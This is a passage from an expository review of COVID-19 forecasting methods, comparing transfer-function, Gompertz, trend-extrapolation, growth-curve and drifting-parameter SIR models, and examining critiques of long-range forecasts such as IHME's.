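The similarity between the two epidemics, which Young and Chen call "fortuitous", was not entirely chance. Italy imposed a national lockdown on 9 March and the UK on 23 March, so the Italian figures also showed, two weeks early, how a lockdown affects daily deaths. The epidemics diverged over the summer. By late September the UK's second wave was slightly ahead of Italy's, so when cases surged in October, forecasters could no longer use Italy's figures as an early guide to the UK's.

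The same technique works with any series that leads deaths. Young and Chen also applied it to the number of COVID-19 patients in UK hospitals and again found a pure delay of 15 days. They show three-week forecasts made from two dates a week apart. The transfer function covers the first 15 days, and the harmonic regression supplies the rest.

The 15-day delay is better understood as the value that best lines up two smooth curves than as a literal delay. A pure delay of 15 days would mean that today's patients have no effect on deaths in the next two weeks, but many patients die sooner. Challen and colleagues put the average time from admission to death at only about eight days. There is also no reason to expect the 15-day value to hold when treatment or the age of patients changes.

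Young and Chen saw clear signs that the relationship was changing, and advised forecasters to re-estimate it every few days. Mills, in *Modelling the link between Covid-19 cases, hospital admissions and death*, found a similar change in England, where a given rise in infections led to far fewer admissions and deaths as treatment improved and vaccination spread. A transfer function fitted in one season would have predicted too many deaths in a later one.

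### A model that generates its own waves

Young and Chen's last model needs no leading series. It is a nonlinear differential equation in which the acceleration of daily deaths depends on their current level and rate of change. The coefficients also vary with the rate of change, so the equation is unstable when deaths are rising, which makes them grow exponentially, and stable when deaths are falling, which makes them decay. The model can produce a whole wave, and sometimes several, from its starting values.

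To reproduce the UK's second wave with the equation, Young and Chen had to add a tiny constant input from 24 August 2020, equal to one extra death every 73 days. They estimated the input's size and start date from the data along with the other parameters, and the date fell close to the first signs of trouble after restrictions had eased. The equation could therefore describe the second wave once it had begun, but could not predict when one would begin.

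Their forecast from 25 October ran for 44 days, to 7 December, when they finished the paper. Actual deaths followed the forecast quite well. Three daily counts fell outside the 95% interval because the weekly cycle had become much stronger than in October.

This is one forecast, and its intervals were wide. England also entered a second national lockdown on 5 November, 11 days into the forecast, which the equation does not account for. Most deaths in the following weeks came from infections before the lockdown, but it must have made some difference by early December, so the match was probably partly luck.

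Young and Chen intended their model for short-term forecasts with regular updates, and they warn that both the date and the height of the second peak may be "poorly defined". The Alpha variant then spread, and on 20 January 2021 the UK recorded 1,820 deaths, or 26.8 per million, which was off the scale of their graph. They suggest that the model could account for the variant with another added input, like the one for August. Such an input would help the model fit past data, but a forecaster in October could not have known it would be needed.

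### The dynamic Gompertz model

Harvey and Kattuman (2021), in *A farewell to R*, also let a trend drift, but they track a different quantity, g, which is each day's new cases divided by the total number of cases up to the day before. If a country has had 10,000 cases and reports 800 more, g is 0.08. In a typical epidemic wave, g falls steadily because the total keeps growing while new cases slow down and eventually decline.

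If the logarithm of g falls along a straight line, the cumulative total follows a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off. Real epidemics do not keep to one curve for long, so in the dynamic version the slope of the line can change every day:

- ln g_t = δ_t + ε_t
- δ_t = δ_(t−1) + γ_(t−1)
- γ_t = γ_(t−1) + ζ_t

The level of the trend is δ, its slope is γ, and ε and ζ are random disturbances. The first line can also include an effect for each day of the week. This is a state-space model, in which hidden quantities (here the level and slope) change over time and the analyst has only noisy observations of them.

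The Kalman filter estimates the level and slope of ln g. Each day it predicts ln g from the latest estimates, compares the prediction with the actual value, and adjusts both estimates to close part of the gap. The size of the adjustment depends on q, the variance of the changes in slope divided by the variance of the noise. Harvey and Kattuman usually estimate q at between 0.001 and 0.01 and suggest 0.005 as a default. At 0.005, the estimated slope is in effect the difference between ln g over the last four days and over the 17 days before them. A higher q makes the model respond faster to changes but makes its forecasts less stable.

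Daily cases grow at a rate of g + γ, because new cases equal g times the cumulative total, which grows at rate g, while g itself changes at rate γ. Multiplying the growth rate of daily cases by a generation interval of four days and adding one gives an estimate of R, which Harvey and Kattuman treat as a by-product. They point out that forecasts of cases, unlike forecasts of R, can be checked against outcomes.

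For England on 4 February 2021, they estimate δ at −5.433 and γ at −0.046. These values imply that g was 0.0044, daily cases were shrinking by about 4.2% a day, and R was about 0.83. If γ stays constant, daily cases fall by 45% in two weeks. Their forecast for those two weeks tracked both the trend and the weekly pattern. England was under lockdown and cases were falling steadily, so a forecast that held R constant would have done almost as well, predicting a fall of 44%.

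The two approaches differ when cases are rising. In an epidemic with 1,000 cases a day, g = 0.08 and γ = −0.03, for example, cases grow by 5% a day.

| Days ahead | Cases with constant growth | Cases with the Gompertz trend | Growth per day with the Gompertz trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,420 | 1,340 | 3.5% |
| 14 | 2,010 | 1,640 | 2.3% |
| 21 | 2,860 | 1,850 | 1.3% |
| 28 | 4,060 | 1,960 | 0.5% |

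The Gompertz forecast peaks after about 33 days because growth was already slowing in the earlier data. Nothing in the model represents immunity, caution or a lockdown. Assuming that the slowdown will continue is often sensible, since people and governments react to rising cases, and it guards against the absurdly high forecasts that a constant R can produce. But if a wave keeps growing at the same rate, the forecast will be too low. When γ is positive, as it can be at the start of a new wave, Harvey and Kattuman advise against using the formula to predict the growth rate, and would quote only the current doubling time.

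This happened in Florida in June 2020. The slope turned positive at the beginning of the month, and the estimate of R reached 1.5 by the end of it. The estimate was about 1.1 on 12 July and 0.91 a month later. In Germany, also in June, an outbreak at a meat-processing plant pushed up the official estimate of R. The Gompertz estimate rose much less because the filter treated most of the jump as noise. This was correct, since cases did not keep rising nationwide.

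The Kalman filter also measures how uncertain the slope is. In both Germany and Florida, the slope's standard deviation was about 0.0275, or nearly three percentage points of daily growth. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11 in R, which is several times what EpiEstim would give for a large national count, and more believable. An error of two standard deviations in the slope, carried forward for 14 days, makes the forecast too high or too low by a factor of more than two, even if the slope doesn't change during that time.

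From early 2021, the British economic research institute NIESR used the models to project new cases in its published *Weekly Covid-19 Tracker* (2021). The projections covered the UK, its nations and the English regions, and appeared weekly at first, then every two weeks from June.

### Extrapolating through breaks

A trend with a drifting slope adjusts slowly to sudden breaks, which are common in reported data. In autumn 2020, a spreadsheet in an obsolete file format left almost 16,000 English cases out of the daily counts for a week, and they were then added over two days. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021), in *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data*, designed their method for this kind of series. From mid-March 2020, the three Oxford econometricians published forecasts about four times a week, eventually for some 50 countries, 50 US states and more than 300 English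 local authorities.

One method models the logarithm of cumulative cases or deaths. Within a short window of data, it starts with far more straight-line segments than the trend could need and uses an algorithm to discard those the data do not support. It repeats this as the window moves along the series and averages the results. The resulting trend can bend gently or break abruptly. To forecast, the method projects the trend and the irregular remainder separately, damping the trend so that it flattens out, and repeats the weekly pattern from the most recent week.

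They had not expected a weekly pattern and added it only in July 2020, but it proved to matter a great deal. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which also published forecasts, left it out until November. The laboratory's forecasts for Brazil were consistently too low if they started from a Monday, when reported deaths were at their weekly low, and too high if they started from a Thursday.

Doornik and colleagues compared their one-week forecasts for US states with those other teams had submitted to the CDC. For deaths between mid-May and early July 2020, their median error was 1.87%, which ranked fourth of 16. The ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, had a median error of 1.72%. From August to the start of January, they ranked 11th of 30 for deaths, and a variant of their method that averages several forecasts ranked sixth. For cases, they ranked 19th of 29.

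These percentages look small because they are relative to cumulative totals. If a state has had 3,000 deaths and 150 more people die in a week, an error of 1.87% in the new total is about 59 deaths, or 39% of that week's toll. The ranking is still informative because every team's error was calculated the same way. A method that used no epidemiology was competitive at forecasting one week ahead.

In the six largest Latin American countries that Doornik and colleagues covered, the Los Alamos forecasts were more accurate one day ahead, but by day seven theirs had the lower median error, at 0.67% against 0.99% for deaths and 1.01% against 1.20% for cases. Linking the two series can also spread errors from one to the other, as happened in Chile. In June 2020 the Chilean authorities revised the case total upwards without correcting the earlier days, so cases seemed to surge. The Los Alamos model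 linked deaths to cases, so its death forecast jumped too, although actual deaths did not. Doornik and colleagues forecast each series separately, so their case forecast was badly wrong for a time but their death forecast was unaffected.

They never forecast more than seven days ahead. They examined long-range forecasts of deaths in Brazil by Los Alamos and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, and the institute's forecasts for the UK. The outcomes were often very far from the forecasts, and the published intervals did not indicate that such large errors were likely. They concluded that forecasters cannot predict as far ahead as they think.

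Their own intervals were sometimes too narrow even one week ahead. For US deaths from August onwards, 30% of outcomes fell outside the intervals instead of the expected 20%, mostly because deaths were higher than forecast.

### A growth curve for cases and deaths together

Congdon (2021), in *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, went further ahead, to 20 days, by assuming much more about the shape of the epidemic. He used the Richards curve, in which expected new cases are

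r × C × (1 − (C/K)^a).

C is the number of cases so far, K is the final total, r is the early growth rate, and a determines how the wave goes from rising to falling. When C is small, cases grow exponentially. As C approaches K, new cases fall to zero.

The final number of cases, K, is hard to estimate early in a wave, because the curve is then almost exactly exponential and the data contain almost no information about where it will end. Congdon found that this difficulty lasts until some way past the peak, so he added outside information. He modelled deaths with a second Richards curve, whose final total is K times a fatality ratio. His starting value for that ratio was the European Union's figure of 10.1% of reported cases on 20 April 2020, which he then updated with the UK data.

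He made forecasts from 20 April, 10 May and 30 May and compared them with the average number of daily cases and deaths over the next 20 days. The results depended on how he modelled the noise. Forecasts from the later dates were too low with the negative binomial distribution, which most epidemic models use, and with a log-normal distribution. With a heavier-tailed distribution, based on Student's t, the 95% interval for cases comfortably contained the outcome in May and June. A heavy-tailed distribution allows for occasional extreme days, so a single spike has less influence on the curve.

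That finding is useful to anyone who works with raw daily counts, but the test was lenient. A 20-day average can be right even when the forecasts are too high for the first ten days and too low for the last ten. Congdon's estimate of the final number of cases also rose as he added data, because UK cases declined more slowly than the curve allowed.

By August cases were rising again, so there was no final number to estimate, and Congdon had to add a second curve starting in the last days of July. He could place its start only after cases had begun to rise again. A forecaster using the single curve in mid-July would have predicted the end of the epidemic.

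### Changes of policy

These methods cannot foresee a lockdown or a reopening, as both their critics and their users say. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) warn on their website, in *COVID-19 short-term forecasts Deaths 2021-10-04*, that successful measures against the virus would "invalidate our forecasts". In their article they hope this happens, since the forecasts are meant to inform decisions that might prevent them from coming true. NIESR described its projections as based on current policies.

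An epidemic model cannot predict a lockdown either. A modeller can represent one by lowering the contact rate, but still has to guess the date and the effect. Someone using Young and Chen's equation could likewise add an input of an assumed size on an assumed date. In both cases the result is a scenario. The epidemic model has the advantage that contact rates have a meaning outside the model, so a modeller can draw on surveys or on experience from other countries. For an input like the one of 24 August, the modeller can only go by the last time it happened.

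The more practical concern is how fast a model adjusts after a change. When a lockdown begins, infections fall within days, but infections from the first day take nine or ten days to show up as cases. A Gompertz model with the default setting then needs several more days of data for its slope to mostly adjust, so its case forecasts will be too high for about two weeks. Harvey and Kattuman suggest raising q when policy has changed sharply, which shortens the delay but makes the forecasts more volatile.

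Forecasts of deaths based on the number of hospital patients are less affected by new government measures, because these cannot help people who are already in hospital. Up to the length of the delay between hospitalisation and death, a transfer function gives nearly the same forecast whatever the government does today, and that forecast should be nearly right. Beyond the delay, the forecast depends on patients who have not yet been admitted, so the forecaster must again extend a trend.

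## Epidemic models whose parameters drift

With constant parameters, the SIR model produces only one wave. Infections rise until too few susceptible people are left to sustain them, then fall. In Europe, the first wave ended before most people had caught the virus, and by October 2020 much of the continent was in a second. To keep forecasting with the model, modellers had to let its parameters change. Some split the epidemic into stages, usually at the dates of lockdowns, and fitted new parameters to each. In *Forecasting COVID-19 Cases Based on a Parameter-Varying Stochastic SIR Model*, Hespanha, Chinchilla and colleagues (2021) let the parameters drift a little every day and estimated the drift from the daily counts. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* describes an earlier model of Ebola in Sierra Leone in 2014–15, whose transmission rate followed a daily random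 walk.

### The equations

On day t, a population of N people includes S(t) who are susceptible and I(t) who are infectious. The rest are removed, meaning that they can no longer infect anyone. Leaving out chance variation, the model moves people between the groups once a day:

- n(t) = β(t) × I(t) × S(t) / N
- S(t+1) = S(t) − n(t)
- I(t+1) = I(t) + n(t) − γ × I(t)

Here n(t) is the number of new infections, β(t) is the infection rate and γ is the removal rate. If γ is 0.1, a tenth of the infectious group leaves each day, so people stay in the group for ten days on average. A patient who isolates counts as removed long before recovering, so γ depends on quarantine and contact tracing as well as on the disease.

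The reproduction number in this model is R = (β/γ) × (S/N). Srivastava (2022), in *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections*, proves that the SIR model amounts to a renewal equation whose weights shrink by the same proportion each day. For a forecaster, the SIR model adds the factor S/N, which corrects for immunity, a correction that Bhatia and colleagues had to make separately.

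Two more equations link the model to the published counts:

- reported cases: y(t) = φ(t) × n(t) + noise
- reported deaths: d(t) = ω(t) × I(t) + noise

The reporting rate φ is the share of new infections that authorities report, and the death rate ω is the share of infectious people whose deaths they report on a given day. Neither equation contains a delay, so the model can reproduce the lag between infection and death only by keeping people infectious for a long time or by shifting ω.

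Finally, β, φ and ω follow random walks:

- β(t+1) = β(t) + a random step
- φ(t+1) = φ(t) + a random step
- ω(t+1) = ω(t) + a random step

The steps are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Their typical size varies by parameter and region and comes from that region's data. After the last day of data, the best guess for β is its latest estimated value, and the variance around that guess grows by the same amount every day.

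### Estimating the hidden path

Nobody observes S, I, β, φ or ω, so Hespanha and colleagues search for the most probable path, a set of daily values for all the hidden quantities from the first day of data to the last day of the forecast. A path is more probable when it reproduces the counts with less noise and smaller steps in the parameters. These two requirements conflict, and the variances determine the compromise. The larger the steps β can take, the more closely the path follows bumps in the counts instead of treating them as noise.

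The variances are unknown too, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Hold the variances fixed and find the most probable path.
2. Hold the path fixed and find the variances that make the observed counts most probable, allowing for the uncertainty around the path.
3. Repeat until the variances stop changing. To save time, the researchers stopped after 30 rounds.

The more steeply the probability drops as a value moves away from its estimate on the best path, the more precisely the data determine that value. Laplace's method estimates the uncertainty by approximating the probability with a normal distribution whose width depends on this steepness. This is much faster than simulating thousands of histories.

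However, a normal distribution is symmetric, unlike the uncertainty in an epidemic forecast. If 1,000 daily cases are as likely to halve as to double, a fair interval might run from 500 to 2,000, which no symmetric interval around 1,000 can match. The upper limits, which Hespanha and colleagues consider most useful to planners, are probably the least accurate.

In nearly every region, the estimated variance of chance fluctuations in infections and removals was zero or negligible. Almost all the uncertainty came from the drifting parameters and noisy reporting. This is another reason to distrust the narrow intervals that a model with only Poisson noise produces for a large country.

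### What cases and deaths cannot reveal

Suppose a town of 100,000 people reports 100 cases and 2 deaths today, and γ is 0.1. The two columns below describe very different epidemics that produce the same reports.

| | A quarter of infections reported | Half of infections reported |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Infectious people | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Infection rate β | 0.25 | 0.5 |
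| Death rate ω | 0.1% a day | 0.2% a day |
| New infections today | 400 | 200 |
| Reported cases today | 100 | 100 |
| Reported deaths today | 2 | 2 |
| Reported cases tomorrow | 109 | 109 |

R is 2 in both columns, and the reports stay identical however long the model runs. Case and death counts therefore cannot show whether the authorities are finding a quarter of infections or half of them. Hespanha and colleagues proved this for their model in general. They dealt with it by setting φ to 100% on the first day, so in some places it later rose above 100%. Such values mean that reporting had improved since the start, and cannot be read as literal reporting rates. The forecasts of reported cases are unaffected.

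A model is identifiable if its inputs and outputs determine its parameters. Massonis, Banga and Villaverde (2020), in *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 36 models of this family and checked 255 versions of them. They distinguish structural problems, which would remain even with perfect data, from practical ones, which arise when the available data contain too little information. They also cite a study of the Wuhan outbreak that attributed wide variation between predictions to non-identifiability. That finding seems to contradict the claim that forecasts can still be reliable when a model is not identifiable.

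The two claims are compatible because forecasts can stay accurate under only a particular kind of ambiguity. Both columns of the table imply 20,000 more reported cases if every susceptible person caught the virus (80,000 × 25% and 40,000 × 50%). If the forecaster gets that number wrong, the forecast can be wrong too.

Another hypothetical town of 100,000, where everyone was susceptible at first, has reported 5,000 cases and now has an R of 1.2. If the authorities found half of all infections, 90% of people are still susceptible, and another 1,000 reported cases will lower R to 1.17. If they found only a tenth, 50% are still susceptible, and the same 1,000 reported cases will lower R to 0.96, so the epidemic will start to shrink. Since β can drift, past counts may fit both assumptions about equally well.

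The assumed reporting rate mattered little in 2020, when few people had been infected. Srivastava found that it made no difference to short-term forecasts early in the pandemic. Gibson, Reich and Sheldon (2020), in *Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, also found little effect, but expected a larger one as populations approached herd immunity.

The ambiguity in the table is harmless for forecasts but a problem for scenarios. Vaccinating 20,000 susceptible people in the town with a perfectly effective vaccine would lower R to 1.5 if a quarter of infections are reported, but to 1 if half are. A modeller who can forecast next week's cases well may therefore still be unable to predict what a vaccination campaign would achieve.

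### Forecasts for 144 regions

Hespanha and colleagues tested the model on 144 countries and regions from March to December 2020. They refitted it every week, starting on the first Wednesday with 21 days of data, and forecast cases and deaths 7, 14 and 21 days ahead. This required more than 4,500 fits, each using only data from before the forecast.

The earliest forecasts varied greatly in accuracy and often had very wide intervals. The intervals narrowed only after four to five weeks of data, by which time a first wave could be near its peak.

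Deaths mostly fell inside the 95% intervals at all three horizons. Among the regions shown in the paper, the main exceptions were California in late May, India in mid-June, Texas in mid-July and São Paulo in late November. Cases fell outside more often, including in Italy and the UK in late April and mid-October, and in California and Texas in late May and through most of June. Hespanha and colleagues attribute the difference to superspreading events and changes in testing, which can move case counts abruptly.

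These results are hard to judge. The paper gives no overall coverage figure, only plots for 12 of the regions. The plots of past forecasts show only the upper limit of each interval, so a reader can see when an outcome was above the interval but not when it was below. There is no baseline forecast either, so the plots don't show whether the model did better than a simple rule.

The researchers also smoothed all the counts with a seven-day average before fitting, which makes the target easier to predict than raw daily counts. Averaging also makes the errors on neighbouring days similar, although the model treats them as independent. Some of the estimated changes in transmission may therefore be reporting noise.

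The model was too flexible, so in several places its forecasts swung widely from one week to the next, for example in the UK in September and October and in Germany for most of the second half of the year.

### Which parameters should drift

Hespanha and colleagues compared six versions of the model that differed in which parameters could vary over time. When all parameters were constant, the second wave fell far outside the intervals in every dataset that had one. When only β varied, the model could follow the data, but it needed so much noise or such large changes in β that the intervals were usually wider than those of versions with more varying parameters.

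Letting φ vary over time as well made the largest difference. In spring 2020 many countries tested mainly hospital patients, and by autumn they were testing far more widely, so the second wave often had more reported cases than the first but not more deaths. If φ were constant, a forecaster would have to treat the extra cases found by wider testing as extra infections.

Letting parameters other than β and φ vary over time seldom improved the forecasts. In many regions, the forecasts were much the same whether all four parameters varied or only β and φ did. In most regions, holding the death rate ω constant made the forecasts more accurate and the intervals narrower, without many more outcomes falling outside them. It also removed most of the weekly swings.

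A constant death rate is certainly wrong over nine months in which treatment improved, but assuming one probably helped because it ties the number of infectious people to the number of deaths. Under that assumption, if reported deaths rise, there must be more infectious people, and if cases rise without deaths, φ must have gone up. When the death rate ω can vary too, either change has several possible explanations, and the algorithm may choose a different one each week.

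The researchers compared the versions by looking at plots from many regions, without scoring the forecasts, after they had seen the outcomes. A forecaster in June 2020 would not have known which version to choose.

### SIkJα: fitting with recent data

The same drift can come from giving old data less weight. Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna (2020), in *Fast and Accurate Forecasting of COVID-19 Deaths Using the SIkJα Model*, group recent cases into k blocks of J days each. With two blocks of seven days, the equation is

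new cases = (1 − C/(gN)) × (b₁ × cases in the last 7 days + b₂ × cases in the 7 days before).

C is the number of cases reported so far, and b₁ and b₂ are infection rates. The constant g is the share of infections that authorities report, multiplied by the share of the population that can take part in the epidemic. The bracket at the front therefore acts as the susceptible fraction.

If g is fixed in advance, the equation is linear in b₁ and b₂, so a weighted regression can estimate them at once. Estimating g together with the other parameters gave worse forecasts. The α in the name sets how fast old data lose weight. In the version Srivastava describes, the squared error from t days ago counts α^t times as much as today's. With α at 0.9, data from a week ago have 48% of today's weight, and data from four weeks ago have 5%.

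A second regression forecasts deaths from recent cases, and is fitted to the last 50 days without discounting older days. By default it uses two weeks of cases, so a forecast of deaths ten days ahead already depends mostly on forecast cases. Fitting the model to every US state and producing 100 days of forecasts took Srivastava and colleagues 3.18 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

One test compared SIkJα's two-week forecasts of US deaths, issued between 10 May and 28 June 2020, with those of seven other teams. Other teams used different records of deaths, so the comparison was made separately for each of three data sources. SIkJα had the lowest error for daily deaths in all three, though only narrowly in one, at 22.0 against 23.0 for a model from UCLA. On the 31 states where the sources agreed, the UCLA model had a slightly lower error, at 48.1 against 48.7. All seven other models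 also used SIR-type equations, so the differences must have come largely from how each team estimated the parameters and projected them. The test scored only central forecasts, not intervals.

Fixing g was convenient only in the short term. Srivastava and colleagues found that 1/40 generally worked well, but this value implies that the epidemic ends when 2.5% of the population has tested positive. By the end of 2020, the United States had reported cases in more than twice that share. Later versions of the model took reporting rates from antibody surveys and then, from early 2022, from wastewater.

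Srivastava also added variants to the model, which let it anticipate some changes in transmission. Suppose the old variant is shrinking by 2% a day and a new one, with 10% of cases, is growing by 8%. Total cases are falling by 1% a day. If both rates hold for two weeks, the new variant will have about 31% of cases and the total will be rising by about 1% a day. A model that tracks only the total would project that cases will keep falling. The method needs genetic sequencing data, which arrived one to two weeks late, so the model also had to estimate the variant's current share.

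### A Bayesian model of US deaths

Gibson and colleagues built a fuller epidemic model, MechBayes, for weekly forecasts of deaths in US states. It adds an exposed group, for people who are infected but not yet infectious, and a group for people who will die but have not died yet. The second group supplies the delay before death that the model of Hespanha and colleagues lacks. In their priors, Gibson and colleagues assume about four days from infection to infectiousness, two days of infectiousness before isolation, a 1% fatality rate and 25 days in the group who will die.

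In MechBayes, the infection rate β follows a random walk on a logarithmic scale, so it can't become negative, and the share of infections detected follows another. For forecasts of up to four weeks, MechBayes holds β at its average over the last ten days instead of continuing its walk. The assumed daily step in β was about 20%. If the walk had continued, the 95% range for β after two weeks would have run from less than a quarter of its current value to more than four times it, which is too wide for a useful forecast.

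Forecasts issued between May and October 2020 had an average error of 33 deaths per state per week, compared with 47 for a baseline. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the average error was 45, compared with 63 for the baseline. The 95% intervals contained 94.8% of outcomes, but intervals meant to contain a smaller share were somewhat too wide.

To find out which parts of the model mattered, Gibson and colleagues reran the forecasts with parts removed:

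| Version | Average error in weekly deaths |
|---|---|
| Cases and deaths, detection rate drifts | 27.9 |
| Deaths only, detection rate constant | 37.5 |
| Cases and deaths, detection rate constant | 134.7 |

Using case data improved the forecasts of deaths only if the detection rate could change. With a constant rate, the forecasts were far better without case data. This is stronger evidence for a drifting φ than the plots for 144 regions, because it is backed by forecast scores.

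MechBayes still made some very large errors. Its four-week forecast for Florida, dated 25 July 2020, was 2,861 deaths too high because the model estimated rapid growth from recent data, which reporting problems may have distorted, and projected that growth forward. Its flexibility also made it sensitive to backlogs and corrections in the counts. The MechBayes team checked forecasts by eye and spread known backlogs over earlier days by hand, whereas the SIkJα forecasts ran without human intervention and were occasionally strange as a result.

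### What a random walk contributes

A fair objection is that a random walk in β contains no information about the future. β is as likely to rise as to fall, so the central forecast is close to the one obtained by holding β constant, and it misses the same turning points.

The reply, as with letting R vary in EpiNow2, is that the walk gives a better account of how wrong the forecast may be. Suppose 1,000 people are infectious, the number is steady, and the forecaster knows today's β exactly. If β changes by about 0.01 a day and people stay infectious for five days on average, R typically moves by about 0.13 in a week. The 95% ranges for the number of infectious people are then:

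| Days ahead | β held constant | β follows a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,000 | 830 to 1,210 |
| 14 | 1,000 | 570 to 1,750 |
| 21 | 1,000 | 350 to 2,860 |

The ranges widen quickly because each change in β affects growth on every later day. A method that allows only for uncertainty about today's β therefore tends to produce ranges that are too narrow, especially at the longest horizons.

Some evidence suggests that letting parameters drift helps in practice. *A computationally efficient framework for realistic epidemic modelling* (2025) compares a model in which transmission changes daily with models in which it changes only every week or two. The daily model's forecast intervals scored better, and the gap grew with the forecast horizon. But only the daily model also linked neighbouring regions' transmission rates, so the drift may explain only part of the improvement.

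MechBayes held β constant after the last day of data, yet its 95% intervals had almost exactly the right coverage. Uncertainty about recent transmission and a generous allowance for noise evidently made the intervals wide enough in those months. Continuing a random walk into the forecast period is therefore not the only way to get well-calibrated intervals, but it does let the modeller explain where their width comes from.

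The intervals have the right width only if the step size is estimated well. An estimate based on a calm summer, when β changed slowly, may make them too narrow just as schools reopen. The case forecasts that missed in Italy and the UK in mid-October fit this pattern, although the plots aren't enough to confirm it. Normally distributed steps also make sudden jumps in β, such as those caused by a lockdown, very unlikely under the model.

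A modeller can give β a direction by letting its trend persist. Temfack and Wyse (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, do this for four age groups in Ireland, using a second-order random walk in which each day's proportional change in transmission resembles the previous day's. This gives smooth estimates of past transmission, but in a forecast it would extend the latest rise or fall indefinitely, much as the Gompertz trend extends a slowdown. Forecast errors would also grow even faster.

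Otherwise the direction has to come from other data. Hespanha and colleagues suggest adding data series that might explain changes in the parameters. *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model* (O’Dea and Drake, 2022) used mobility and vaccination data for California, and its forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths consistently beat a naive baseline one to four weeks ahead. This doesn't show how much the mobility data contributed, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the link between mobility and transmission weakened.

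## The case that forecasts past two weeks cannot be trusted

When a model's parameters drift, its range of predicted outcomes widens with each day ahead, and eventually the range is too wide to be worth publishing. Sceptics think this happens within two weeks, and that the intervals published in 2020 were far too narrow. Both complaints apply to the best-known forecast of that spring, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the Seattle research centre whose projections White House officials cited at briefings in March and April.

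### The IHME curve

IHME fitted a cumulative normal curve to each state's cumulative deaths, as Marsland and Mehta (2020) explain in *Data-driven modeling reveals a universal dynamic underlying the COVID-19 pandemic*. The curve has three unknowns: the final number of deaths, the date of the peak and the width of the wave. Few states had enough deaths to determine all three. IHME therefore assumed that every wave was about as wide as Wuhan's, and that either the final number of deaths or the time to the peak depended on when social distancing began.

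Daily deaths then follow a bell curve:

deaths on day t = peak × e^(−(t − t₀)² / 2s²),

where t₀ is the day of the peak and s is the width. The growth rate falls by the same amount every day, so after the peak deaths decline faster and faster. With a peak of 2,000 deaths a day and a width of 15 days, the curve gives 10 deaths a day seven weeks later. A steady decline of 3% a day would leave about 450.

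In late March, IHME forecast 81,114 US deaths over four months, with fewer than 10 a day by the first week of June, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness at the University of Washington. There were 731 deaths on 1 June, and the total passed 122,000 by the end of the month, as Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) report in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. IHME had wrongly assumed that every state would adopt social distancing within a week and keep it up. But most people who died on 1 June had caught the virus in early May or before, so reopening probably explains less of the error than the shape of the model's curve does. A review by Johns Hopkins noted that the method could not capture slow declines or resurgences.

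The forecast intervals were also unreliable. In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Marchant, Samia and colleagues found that between 51% and 76% of states had daily deaths outside the initial IHME model's 95% interval, when about 5% should have. IHME's updates did not make the central forecasts more accurate, and some of those forecasts changed a lot. North Carolina's projected deaths fell from 1,534 to 496 in the update of 5 April and were 522 three days later, according to the Caldwell Journal's *New IHME COVID-19 Forecasts Find Lower Hospital Bed Need* (2020). In *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020), IHME forecast a national shortage of 64,175 hospital beds at the peak, with a 95% interval from 7,977 to 251,059, a range too wide to be of much use to planners.

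### A record of failures

Ioannidis and colleagues, an epidemiologist and two statisticians, treat IHME as one case of a general problem. Their argument has five main steps:

1. The data were poor. Early estimates of the fatality rate and of R were too high, and teams fitted their models to inconsistent versions of the death counts.
2. Many models assumed that everyone mixes equally, which exaggerates how many people must be infected before an epidemic stops.
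3. Epidemic models exponentiate their inputs, so small errors become large ones. Ioannidis and colleagues consider this impossible to fix.
4. Extreme forecasts may be more likely to be published, and modellers may adjust their assumptions to fit the prevailing view.
5. Governments acted on the results. Hospitals postponed treatment to make room for patients who mostly never came, and some sent infected patients to nursing homes.

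They support this with a list of forecasts and outcomes, including these:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, month after reopening | over 23,000 deaths | 896 |
| US on 1 June, reported on 4 May | about 3,000 deaths a day | 731 |
| US by end of June, if states reopened | 350,000 deaths in total | 122,700 |
| New York, hospital beds needed | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients on 10 April |

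The misses are enormous, but they are poor evidence about two-week forecasts, because the forecasts for Georgia and for reopening were scenarios and those in the first three rows were made about a month or more ahead. One prediction on the full list also came true. On 10 June, Ashish Jha of Harvard said that the US would pass 200,000 deaths in September even if daily deaths did not rise. Ioannidis and colleagues listed it because daily deaths soon fell well below the 800 to 1,000 he had cited. Daily deaths then rose again, and the total passed 200,000 on 22 September.

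Ioannidis himself had wrongly forecast fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season. In the same paper, he blames the error partly on his failure to foresee how badly nursing homes would be hit.

The paper's short-range evidence is mixed. Four data-driven models forecast the next day's deaths in each US state, and in most states fewer than 20% of the forecasts came within 10% of the actual number. Even good forecasts would often miss by more than that in small states, where daily deaths vary mostly by chance. If a state can expect 5 deaths a day and the counts vary only as Poisson counts do, a perfect forecast of 5 will be within 10% of the outcome on just 18% of days. Only one of the four models, from the University of Texas, had 95% intervals that contained close to 95% of outcomes. The other three models' failure to do so is more serious than the missed counts, because a forecaster can widen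 an interval to allow for chance.

Ioannidis and colleagues also looked at eight models' forecasts, as of 3 June, for US deaths in the week ending 4 July. The central forecasts ranged from 2,419 to 11,190, and the 95% intervals together spanned from under 100 to over 16,000. Deaths that week averaged 516 a day, according to the final version of the paper, or about 3,600 in total. The outcome was within the range of central forecasts, but a reader in June could not have known which model to believe.

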